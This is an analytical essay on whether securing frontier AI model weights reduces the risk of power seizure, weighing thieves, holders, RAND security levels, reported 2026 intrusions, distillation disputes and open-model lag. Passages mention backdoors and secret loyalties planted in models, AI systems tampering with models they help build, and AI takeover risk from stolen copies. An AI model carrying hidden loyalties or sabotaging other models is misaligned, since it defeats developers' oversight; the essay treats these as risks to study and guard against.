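In the case of the dangerous thief, a theft adds three percentage points of risk and removes one, a net increase of two. A 50% chance of theft therefore raises the risk from the holder's 4% to 5%, and a 10% chance raises it to only 4.2%. In the case of the dangerous holder, a theft adds one point and removes five, a net decrease of four. A 50% chance of theft lowers the risk from the holder's 10% to 8%, but a 10% chance lowers it to only 9.6%, so better security leaves everyone in more danger.

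The condition for security to help, that *t* is greater than *c*, doesn't include *h*. A high chance that the holder will seize power is therefore not enough reason to leave the weights unprotected. A critic of weight security also has to show that a second possessor would restrain the holder. In the dangerous-thief example, the holder is slightly more likely to seize power than the thief (4% against 3%), but preventing theft still helps because the thief would do so little to restrain the holder.

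But *c* can't exceed *h*, since a rival can't remove more danger than there was. If the thief is more likely to seize power than the holder, *t* must therefore be greater than *c*, and preventing theft lowers the risk. Amodei and Aschenbrenner rely on a similar argument when they compare an American company with the Chinese government. *c* can also be negative. If a theft frightened the holder's government into hastily automating its army, the holder could become more dangerous, and preventing the theft would lower the risk even if the thief were harmless.

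Nobody can measure these quantities directly, but people can investigate what they depend on. Both *q* and *t* depend on who can steal the weights and how many chips the thieves could run them on. If rivals would soon catch up without stealing anything, a theft adds little restraint and *c* is small. The value of *h* depends on whether security binds chief executives and officials as well as engineers, and on whether secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing a plot. If security encourages racing or leads to a single national project, it could change *h* and *c* as well as lower *q*.

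### Security that also restrains the holder

In the examples so far, security has changed only the chance of theft. Some measures would also make it harder for the holder to seize power. In the dangerous-holder example, suppose the same security that cuts *q* to 10% also lowers *h* from 10% to 8.4% and leaves *c* unchanged. The risk is then 8.4% + 0.1 × (1% − 5%), or 8.0%, the same as before the security was added. If *h* fell any further, the security would reduce the overall risk.

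The 1.6 points are the fall in *q* (0.4) multiplied by the net four points that each theft would have removed. Holding *c* fixed slightly favors the case for security. If a second possessor always halved the holder's chance of seizing power, *c* would shrink along with *h*, and the holder's chance would have to fall by about 1.7 points instead.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, drew a similar distinction in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. He had long emphasised the theft of weights as the big risk, but was considering putting more emphasis on integrity, which would keep backdoors and secret loyalties out of a company's models. Preventing theft lowers *q*, while preventing secret loyalties could lower *h*, but only if the checks applied to the company's own leaders. Karnofsky was mostly thinking of outside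 saboteurs and of AI systems that tamper with the models they help to build.

### More than one thief

A frontier model has many potential thieves, and each has its own *q*, *t* and *c*. The formula then becomes:

*R* = *h* + *q*₁(*t*₁ − *c*₁) + *q*₂(*t*₂ − *c*₂) + …

This is rougher than the version with one thief, because the second rival to get a copy probably restrains the holder less than the first did, and all the rivals together can't remove more than *h*.

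Better security usually stops the weakest thieves first. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes this point about a merged project, which would be harder to steal from but a more tempting target. Fewer groups could steal its weights, but China might still succeed because it is among the most capable thieves and would have the strongest motive. RAND's security levels likewise rank attackers by their resources, not by how likely they are to seize power, so moving up one level can reduce the risk of concentrated power while moving up the next increases it.

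Suppose a criminal gang, as well as the rival state in the table, might steal the model in the dangerous-holder example. The gang has a 30% chance of stealing it and, if it succeeds, a 1% chance of seizing power. It would do nothing to restrain the holder. The total risk starts at 8.3%. Security that completely stops the gang lowers the risk to 8.0%. Further security that cuts the state's chance of theft from 50% to 10% raises it to 9.6%, so the company would have done better to stop once it had kept out the gang.

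If the rival state is instead an aggressive dictatorship with a 9% chance of seizing power if it gets the model, the risk starts at 12.3%. Removing the gang lowers it to 12.0%, and cutting the dictatorship's chance of theft to 10% lowers it further to 10.4%. In this case, most of the reduction comes from the expensive security that holds off a state.

*Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a forum post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, gives a reason to take small groups more seriously, even if 1% seems too high for a gang. The post predicts that other companies' models, and eventually open models, will match those abilities, after which a smaller group could attack important digital infrastructure at a time of its choosing. That seems plausible, but disrupting a government is much easier than replacing one, so the post is more convincing about a faction that already has friends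 in the army than about ordinary criminals.

### Four kinds of holder

**One dominant company.** Critics of weight security have their best case when a company has no close competitor, because *h* may then be high and a second possessor could make a large difference. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a very fast version of this scenario, in which the first project to build artificial general intelligence decides what happens next in the world. That project would choose whether to publish its models or give the weights to political leaders. Even so, *c* is large only if the thief can keep up with the company, which is hard if the company's models are improving that quickly. The thieves most able to keep up are large states, and some of those would be very dangerous themselves. Preventing theft from a dominant company could therefore help or hurt, depending mostly on which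 state would otherwise steal the weights.

**Several rival companies.** If five companies have similar models, they already restrain one another to some extent, and a sixth copy in a thief's hands adds little. The thief would also face five opponents with comparable AI, so *t* should be lower too. Both terms are small, and the case for security then rests on whether the thief has something that the companies lack, such as an army. (For this group, *h* has to cover the chance that any of the companies seizes power, alone or with the others.)

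Security at only some of the companies also does very little to prevent theft. Karnofsky pointed out that if ten companies have similar models and three of them become impossible to steal from, a state will steal from one of the other seven. Suppose each of the ten has an independent 20% chance of losing its model. The chance that at least one does is about 89%, and perfect security at three of them lowers it only to about 79%. Protecting only some companies against sabotage is more useful, because if attackers had corrupted the models of seven companies, it would still be very valuable to have three that could be trusted.

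Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants this kind of arrangement without any theft. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, he calls a monopoly or oligopoly on AI terrible. His group's "Plan A" is a deal in which the United States and China slow down AI development and make companies publish their research, so that other companies and countries can catch up. The plan bans open weights, though *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, which defends the plan, says it would still work reasonably well without the ban. Supporting many holders is therefore compatible with wanting each to guard its weights.

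**A democratic government's project.** Securing the weights may itself help put them under government control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the US government may seek more control over AI as it recognises what is at stake. The formula treats *h* as fixed while security improves, but a company that needs the government's help to reach RAND's highest security level may end up sharing control with the government or giving it up entirely.

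A government that took over the weights would answer to courts, voters and a legislature, but it would also command an army. 80,000 Hours gives government oversight as an example of a measure that could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Forethought expects a single project to be closely tied to the government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power. It asks what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it was powerful enough. In the dangerous-thief example, better security lowered the risk by 0.8 percentage points. If that security came with a government takeover that raised *h* from 4% to 4.8%, the whole benefit would disappear.

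Theft would be a poor remedy for this, because the most likely thief is a foreign autocracy, and its copy of the weights would do little to protect citizens from their own president. So *t* is probably greater than *c*, and once a democratic project exists, it makes sense to prevent theft from it, even for someone who thinks creating it was a mistake.

If an autocratic government holds the weights, it has already seized power at home, so *h* must mean something else, such as the chance that it comes to dominate other countries or makes its own rule permanent. If the likely thief is a democracy with working courts and a free press, *t* may be low and *c* high, in which case strong security would make the world more dangerous. For example, good Chinese security would help stop anyone else from getting the secret military model that Amodei fears.

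Few people who favour weight security want autocracies to have it, so most of them already accept, to some extent, that the answer depends on who holds the weights. But security methods spread, so if American researchers publish a cheap way to stop theft, Chinese companies can use it too. Some security might be desirable even in an autocracy, because the thief could be a group of officers or a terrorist organisation rather than a democracy.

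### Safeguards that help whoever is in control

Nobody knows which of these holders will have the best models in ten years. A natural response is to look for safeguards that lower the risk in every plausible future, whoever is in control. Governments already test policies in a similar way. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes several futures that policymakers can use for this, and the uncertainties it covers include how concentrated AI development will be and how accessible models will be.

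A safeguard is scenario-robust if it lowers *R* for every plausible combination of *h*, *q*, *t* and *c*. Preventing theft fails this test, because it raises *R* whenever *c* is greater than *t*. Lowering *h* passes, so long as the measure doesn't make something else worse. Keeping chips away from likely thieves lowers *t* but may still fail. A thief with few chips is also less able to restrain the holder, so *c* falls too, and the overall risk may rise if the holder is dangerous.

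A package of measures can avoid increasing the risk even if one part of it would increase the risk alone. Suppose security cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 10%. In the worst case for security, a theft would remove all of the danger from the holder, and the thief would pose none. The risk is then half of *h* before the security and nine-tenths of the new *h* afterwards, so it doesn't rise if the package also cuts *h* by at least 44%, say from 10% to about 5.5%. A package that did this would not increase the risk whoever the holder and the thief were. In less extreme cases a much smaller cut would be enough, and the cut needed in the dangerous-holder example was about a sixth.

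Forethought describes processes that prevent secret loyalties and research into better information security as "robustly good" whether there is one Western project or several. The description fits the work on secret loyalties well. It fits security research less well where concentrated power is concerned, because cheaper protection against theft would also help a holder of the weights whose power a theft might have limited. Forethought had other benefits in mind, including keeping dangerous technology from terrorists, so the research may still be worth doing.

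Karnofsky is more sceptical. He told 80,000 Hours that almost anything done about AI could have bad side effects, and that people tend to overestimate how robustly good their work is. He would put the odds of doing good in the very long run only slightly above even. His worry applies even to something as specific as an approval rule, though those odds may be too gloomy in that case. Requiring several people to approve each sensitive use of a model makes a coup harder for the chief executive, but may make one easier for whoever chooses the approvers.

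### What the formula leaves out

The formula takes the holder's lead as given and leaves out how security might affect the race to get it. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests that winning is worth more if the loser can't steal the winner's model, so both sides may hurry. The post calls this effect plausible rather than likely.

It also counts only seizures of power. A terrorist who uses a stolen model to make a weapon adds nothing to *R*, and neither does a government that uses its own model to harass journalists. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, that a company's other precautions are useless if a terrorist or rogue state can steal the model and get around its safety measures. Jordan, who doubts that better security at AI companies is a good thing, set misuse aside and accepted that the case for security is much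 stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse. So preventing the theft may still be right even if *c* is greater than *t*.

Theft also increases the risk of losing control of the AI itself, because it adds another group running the model, perhaps with less care. Karnofsky worries about both AI taking over and the wrong people taking over, and he thinks reducing one danger can increase the other. For example, having fewer projects might make AI easier to supervise while leaving more power with the people who run them.

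Finally, *R* treats every seizure of power as equally bad, which people dispute. Forethought asks whether a higher chance of the United States beating China would be worth a higher chance of the United States becoming a dictatorship, and finds such trade-offs really hard. The formula can account for differences in harm by multiplying each person's chance of seizing power by how bad their rule would be. In the dangerous-holder example, *c* is five times as large as *t*, so preventing the theft reduces the expected harm only if the thief's rule would be more than five times as bad as the holder's. In the dangerous-thief example, *t* is three times as large as *c*, so preventing the theft increases the expected harm only if the holder's rule would be more than three times as bad as the thief's.

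## Who could steal the weights, and what a stolen copy would give them

Whether preventing theft makes a seizure of power less likely depends on who would steal the weights and what they could do with a copy. RAND's 2024 study is still the fullest public evidence about potential thieves, though several break-ins and news reports have since added to it.

### How RAND estimated what attackers can do

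Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for governments, and six worked in the security industry. The others were four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats.

RAND sorted its 38 routes to the weights into nine groups, some of which involve people or buildings rather than software. For each route, it looked for a real attack that had used it. It also kept a few routes that experts thought likely to work soon, or that several of them knew about from attacks that had never become public. The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each route in a single operation. They revised the scores after seeing the early results and arguing about them in workshops.

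The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with basic security, so they aren't estimates of anyone's chance of stealing OpenAI's weights today. Each score also covers only one operation, and a state can try many times. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 65%.

Eight of the 38 routes are probably beyond amateurs, professional hackers and criminal groups, but feasible for state-backed attackers. A company could therefore block every route a criminal group might try and still be vulnerable to a state.

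The experts mostly agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about what states can do. RAND thinks its estimates may be too low, because advanced intruders often stay hidden for years. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check that, but the attacks people discover probably aren't a fair sample of all attacks.

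States also work on a scale that other attackers can't match. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a suggestion by the FBI director that China has more than 175,000 hackers. The second figure deserves some caution, because he was speaking to the congressional committee that sets the FBI's budget.

### Where the leading companies stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Its sources were two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully met level 3. Reuters could not verify the report.

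Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, since an outside reviewer can miss both defences and weaknesses that a company doesn't advertise. But Anthropic had already conceded the main point in a risk report that August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, explains that the company designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The protections do not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers.

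The risk report lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The public version hides caveats about six of them without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore know roughly which controls Anthropic uses, but not how well they work.

OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the reviews. In November it had told the Financial Times, for an earlier article, that it treats protecting its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance." *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by then OpenAI had hired from the CIA, put a former FBI agent in charge of corporate security, and closed off parts of its offices. Anthropic had recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. These are sensible defences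 against spies, but redesigning a data centre takes much longer than hiring former intelligence officers.

### The record of thefts and break-ins

The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier company's weights as of December 2025. Several break-ins have become public since then, but none is known to have led to the theft of such weights.

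In April 2026, contractors who helped train Anthropic's models exploited a flaw in an outside company's software and obtained a key to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. They had access for about two weeks, until Anthropic found out and cut them off within 90 minutes. ai.rud.is reports that nobody reached the weights. Anthropic could end the contractors' access because the model ran on its own computers. It could not have stopped them from using the model if they had copied the weights.

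In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used an Anthropic model to help them break into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). According to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), they were taking part in a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws.

The following month, researchers at the security company Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026) reported that this took less than 12 hours and that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral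 of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for such tests, which Cathedral denied. Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter *AI #192*, called it the scariest hack of that period because the researchers had got into Slack, the messaging service where Anthropic does much of its work.

The October intrusion is mildly reassuring about the weights, since Anthropic evidently keeps them separate from its office software. But internal messages can help a spy learn who has access to the weights and how the company protects them. A foreign intelligence service that got as far as Cathedral did would have no reason to announce it.

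Weights have leaked before without anyone breaking into a company's servers. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody posted it on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online after an employee of one of its customers leaked it. Both models became available to anyone, which would not happen if an intelligence service stole a model and kept it secret.

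### Who is left once the criminals are kept out

A company that reaches level 3 should be able to stop amateurs, criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist organisations and ordinary disgruntled employees. Leaks like LLaMA's should also become rare, because even authorised staff would find the weights hard to copy. A company at level 3 is therefore much less likely to have a leak that spreads power widely. The remaining thieves are mostly states, and a state would give its copy to its own security service. Neither its citizens nor anyone in the country the weights came from would get to use it.

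For OpenAI and Anthropic today, then, better security would mostly keep their models from the security services of major powers, most obviously China's. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a leap in hacking ability. This shows only that he was paying attention to the models, and he didn't accuse anyone of using them against China. But Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that the first AI risk on Chen's list was the threat to China's own political system, and that he complained of "hostile forces" using AI to spread political rumours. A ministry with those priorities would probably use a stolen model against Chinese dissidents as well as foreign governments.

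Such a theft probably adds more danger (*t* in the previous section's formula) than it removes (*c*), if *t* includes the chance that the Chinese government makes its rule permanent or dominates other countries. Preventing the theft would then reduce the overall risk.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that protecting weights from theft "does not address concentration of power." He is right about the model developer's power, but keeping the model from a foreign security service also affects how concentrated power is worldwide.

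The gap between what criminals and states can do may narrow, however. RAND defined its attackers by the number of specialists they could employ, and AI can now do some of the specialists' work. Hacktron, for example, is a small firm that used a model built by its target's competitor. Anthropic expects attackers to improve faster than defences. If a gang with good AI can do in 2028 what only an intelligence agency could do in 2024, a company that doesn't improve its security will in effect drop from level 3 to level 2, and criminals will again be among the likely thieves.

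A state might also lose what it steals. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had belonged to America's National Security Agency. The WannaCry ransomware attack, which the United States later blamed on North Korea, used one of these tools. RAND estimates that it infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

### What it takes to run a copy

A stolen copy may be less restrained than the product the company sells. Some of a company's safeguards are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and these stay on the company's computers. Anthropic offers the same weights as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 has more of these blocking programs, and Anthropic has let only invited organisations use Mythos 5. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would therefore also have the weights of Mythos 5.

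A thief needs little hardware to start running a stolen model. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, two such servers would just hold them, and three would leave ample memory for running the model. At a few hundred thousand dollars each, three servers cost roughly a million dollars, which a state could easily afford and a successful criminal gang could also raise.

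What else a thief can do depends on how much text the model has to read and write. RAND estimated in 2024 that this costs half a cent for about 750 words. At that price, a government could have the model read 20,000 words of messages and phone calls a day from each of a million suspected opponents for roughly 13 cents per person. The total would be $133,000 a day, or $49 million a year. Reading as much from all 1.4 billion people in China would cost about $68 billion a year, a serious expense even for a large state. Newer models may cost more or less to run than RAND assumed, and a government could do the simpler parts of this work with models that anyone can download.

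A thief would need far more computing power to restrain the company that built the model. Matching the company's weapons research, or finding flaws in its software as quickly as the company could, would take a comparable number of copies running at once. Few thieves could run that many. On Gomes's figures, even China as a whole has only about a fifth of the American total of computing power, though that might be enough to make it a real rival to one company. A smaller state or a faction of officers with one room of chips could watch its opponents or plan a coup at home, but could do very little to stop a coup in Washington.

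A shortage of chips therefore greatly reduces a thief's ability to use a stolen model to restrain the original holder, but does much less to protect the thief's own citizens from being targeted with it. This makes a theft less likely to balance power, unless the thief is a state with a great many chips.

### How long a copy stays useful

A stolen model does not improve unless the thief improves it. The contractors gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by late July the UK's AI Security Institute was already testing Mythos 5. Anyone who had copied Mythos Preview in April would have had the newest version for about three months. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, a model outside Anthropic's control, was as capable as Mythos 5 by August. That may overrate GLM 5.3, but if it is nearly right, a thief gains only a short lead over people who wait for other models to catch up.

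A thief might gain more by stealing an unreleased model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions that the August risk report disclosed an internal model, called only Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. Mowshowitz thinks its theft would be extremely bad. The thief would have a better model than any customer could use, and outsiders wouldn't know what abilities to prepare for.

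If AI takes over AI research, stolen copies could go out of date much faster. In Davidson's scenario of three years' progress in four months, a month-old copy would be about nine months behind at the ordinary pace of progress. To keep up, a thief would need enough chips to build a successor from the copy, as Aschenbrenner feared China would do.

How long a stolen copy stays useful depends on whom it is used against. A model that finds software flaws loses much of its value once defenders with a newer model have found and repaired the same flaws. A copy meant to restrain the original holder also loses value, because the holder keeps improving its own models. But a government that uses a stolen model against its own citizens may face opponents with no advanced AI at all, and it could still use a two-year-old copy to read their messages. So a stolen copy would probably remain useful for repression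 after it had stopped restraining the original holder.

That is a reason to prefer preventing theft, though not a conclusive one. Even a brief restraint on a company could matter if it came just when the company's leaders were deciding whether to seize power. A thief could also keep up by stealing each new version, but that would require lasting access to the company's systems. Such access is much harder to get than a single copy, and the most capable states are again the most likely to get it.

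### Why a secret copy is a weak check

A rival's weapon can deter someone only if they know or suspect the rival has it. A chief executive who believes the company has the only powerful model will plan as if no rival has one, even if a copy is running in Beijing. The copy might still help China defend itself once a conflict began, but it wouldn't discourage the chief executive from starting one.

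Thieves usually want to keep their thefts secret. If China announced that it had an American company's model, the company would look for the route Chinese spies had used and close it. China would lose its chance to steal the next version, and the American government might retaliate. China could hint that it had developed a comparable model itself, but the Americans might not believe it and so might not be deterred. The bomb secrets that Soviet spies obtained likewise deterred nobody by themselves. American leaders had to reckon with a Soviet bomb only after detecting its first test.

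Public reports of poor security might provide some deterrence without any announcement. Anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who read the Financial Times in December 2026 has reason to suspect that a foreign state could have the company's models. A plotter who took that seriously might be more careful. But the suspicion would deter a plot at home only if the plotter expected the foreign state to intervene. A government that stole the model for its own advantage might prefer to let its rival fall apart.

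Secrecy also makes the thief more dangerous. If nobody knows about the theft, other countries won't fix the particular flaws the stolen model can find, and dissidents won't know to avoid the services it can read. Announcing the theft would give people some warning and might produce some deterrence, but the thief decides whether to announce it.

### What levels 4 and 5 would cost

RAND gives no total price for its higher levels. Much of the cost would come from slower work, and the experts disagreed most about the measures that would interfere with productivity and collaboration. At level 4, a company would protect the most sensitive parts of its systems with specialised hardware instead of relying on ordinary software. It would check its investors, test its employees' integrity from time to time, and give its security staff the power to refuse compromises on security. It would also need four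 independent layers of defence, up from two at level 3.

At level 5, the company would also have to make its own hardware and software or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers. This would be very hard in an industry where nearly everyone buys chips from the same few firms. Rosen thinks companies would also have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, and that this could slow the development of new models (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

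A company that accepted those costs alone would risk falling behind its competitors, which is the problem Aschenbrenner described. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, wants the government to require all of the companies to do more. Rosen also wants the government to help them by sharing secret threat assessments and lending its specialists.

Nobody has published a convincing estimate of when companies will reach level 5. RAND wrote in 2024 that some of the measures could take years, and advised companies that needed to move up several levels quickly to start the slowest work early. More than two years later, the two leading companies were still at about level 3. At that pace, neither will reach level 5 before the end of the decade, although a frightening theft or a new law could speed up progress considerably.

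Securing the weights may also get harder while the work is under way. Anthropic expects to run its models in more data centres belonging to more companies, some with weaker security than others, and the people who run them may come close to being insiders. It also expects theft to become more tempting as it blocks easier ways of getting at a model's abilities, such as using false accounts or training a rival model on its answers.

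Selling a model makes level 5, the highest security level, especially hard to reach. Weights that serve millions of customers must be on machines that accept requests from outside, and in 2024 RAND thought that no company could use the products then on the market to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A company can keep a model for a few of its own staff on an isolated network, so the first models to reach level 5 will probably be the ones that companies keep for themselves.

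## Whether capability spreads without theft

A rival that can't steal a model may still be able to build one nearly as good. If that takes only a few months, stealing the model saves the rival only those months, and preventing the theft does little to change who has power. The cases for and against weight security both depend on rivals needing much longer to catch up, so that a secured model's abilities stay with its holder.

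Rivals can do their own research, hire people from the leading company or build on published models. They can also train on the leading model's answers, a common practice over which the United States and China are now in a serious dispute.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The developer starts with a model of its own that already handles language reasonably well. It sends the teacher many requests covering the abilities it wants, such as programming, and records the answers. It then trains the student on these pairs, adjusting the student's weights until its answers resemble the teacher's. If this works, the student also gives better answers to requests that the teacher never received.

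A student model trained on a teacher model's answers has its own weights, which may differ from the teacher's in number and arrangement. The student's developer saves money because those answers already reflect much expensive training. In the July statement that Anthropic published, Amodei wrote that distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch. A country short of chips can therefore use distillation to build better models than its chips would otherwise allow.

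Weight security can't stop distillation, because distillation uses the answers that the company sells. RAND's limit on outgoing data slows thieves because weights take up terabytes, but a billion tokens (word fragments) of answers is only about 750 million words, or roughly four gigabytes. Even at one megabyte per second, sending that much text would take little more than an hour. Even if a company reached RAND's highest security level, others could still copy much of its model's ability through distillation unless the company stopped selling access to the model.

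Banning distillation altogether would make little sense. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee in April that the major companies routinely distil their own largest models into smaller, cheaper ones. Google makes its Gemini Flash models this way, and academics often distil commercial models for research. A company therefore has to guess which of its customers are copying its model.

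America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends subtly changing the answers that suspected copiers receive, according to AFCEA, a defence technology association. This would probably make distillation harder, but it closely resembles the policy that Anthropic dropped after researchers objected. A company that followed the advice would get used to quietly giving worse answers to people it considered rivals.

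### The accusations against Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026 CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI jointly accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on a large scale. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of interactions since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The companies allegedly targeted versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

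The White House had made a more specific accusation in July. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, promising performance close to that of Anthropic's Fable 5 (Gordon, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, 2026). Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, wrote in a post that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026).

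China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes this as the Chinese government's first direct response. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and that some credited K3's own technical innovations.

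Even if the accusation is true, it's hard to say how much of K3's ability came from Fable. In an April US government memorandum, Kratsios wrote that distillers can't replicate the full capabilities of American models but can make similar ones and sell them for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Amodei likewise thinks distillation can bring China within a few months of the United States but can't help it catch up or take the lead.

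Distillation can also spread capability more widely than a theft would. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights at the end of July. Any capability it had distilled from Fable would then be available to everyone with enough chips, not just to one intelligence service.

### How far behind the open models are

The best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. A previous Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

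The method favors open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. If an open model's main score must be higher instead, the lag is six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows why the answer depends on how strictly one counts. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. Each score is uncertain by several points, so K2.6 might have been as good as Gemini 3 Pro, or no better than GPT-5.

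The US government's testing centre, CAISI, got a result close to the stricter figure. It found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

Hacking ability matters more for a seizure of power than most of what these indexes measure. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

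A newer estimate is a little less favourable to open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking but only as good as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The claim that it had matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 by August was therefore probably too generous, at least for hacking. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so their figures don't show whether the gap grew between July and October.

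A model six or seven months behind the frontier can still be used to do damage. Later in October, Epoch AI researchers reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal gang with that model could attack ordinary computer users without stealing anything from Anthropic.

### What a lag in months leaves out

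These estimates cover only closed models that outsiders can test, and Epoch AI warns that the leading companies don't always release their most capable models. Between March and June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Progress Report*, 2026).

Even a model that a company releases may spend months in internal use first. Davidson and colleagues note that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 but still hadn't released it when they published their analysis the following April. Suppose a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release. The public is then eight months behind the company's staff. The relevant lag for a coup is the full eight months, because a chief executive planning one would use the best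 internal model.

Epoch AI also says that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions aren't public, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. This is another reason to think the true gap is larger than four months.

A lag in months can also hide how much better the leading model is. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, matching a previous-generation closed model only 3.4 months older. But yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the closed model Fable 5 had already scored 60.

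Besides open models, rival companies could also check a leading company. The best models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta released between February and April 2026 all scored between 155 and 160 on Epoch AI's index, so none of these companies had an obvious monopoly that a theft could have broken. But all four are American, so even if they check one another's executives, they might do little to restrain a president who could give orders to all of them.

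Open models are better placed to restrain a government, since anyone can keep a copy. But most of the best ones now come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them at any time, by choice or on the Chinese government's orders. If they did, the rest of the world would keep the models it had already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind.

### How a short lead could grow

A four-month lead matters more when progress is faster. AI now does part of AI research, so a company with a better model can develop the next one sooner, and that model speeds up the research again. A rival with a weaker model gets less help. This feedback could turn a modest lead into a very large one.

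Davidson gives a 40% chance that, once AI takes over AI research, three years' progress will happen in four months, nine times the recent pace. Buying more chips, designing better ones or using a larger share of them for research would speed up progress further. The estimate is one researcher's judgement, and it leaves a 60% chance of slower progress.

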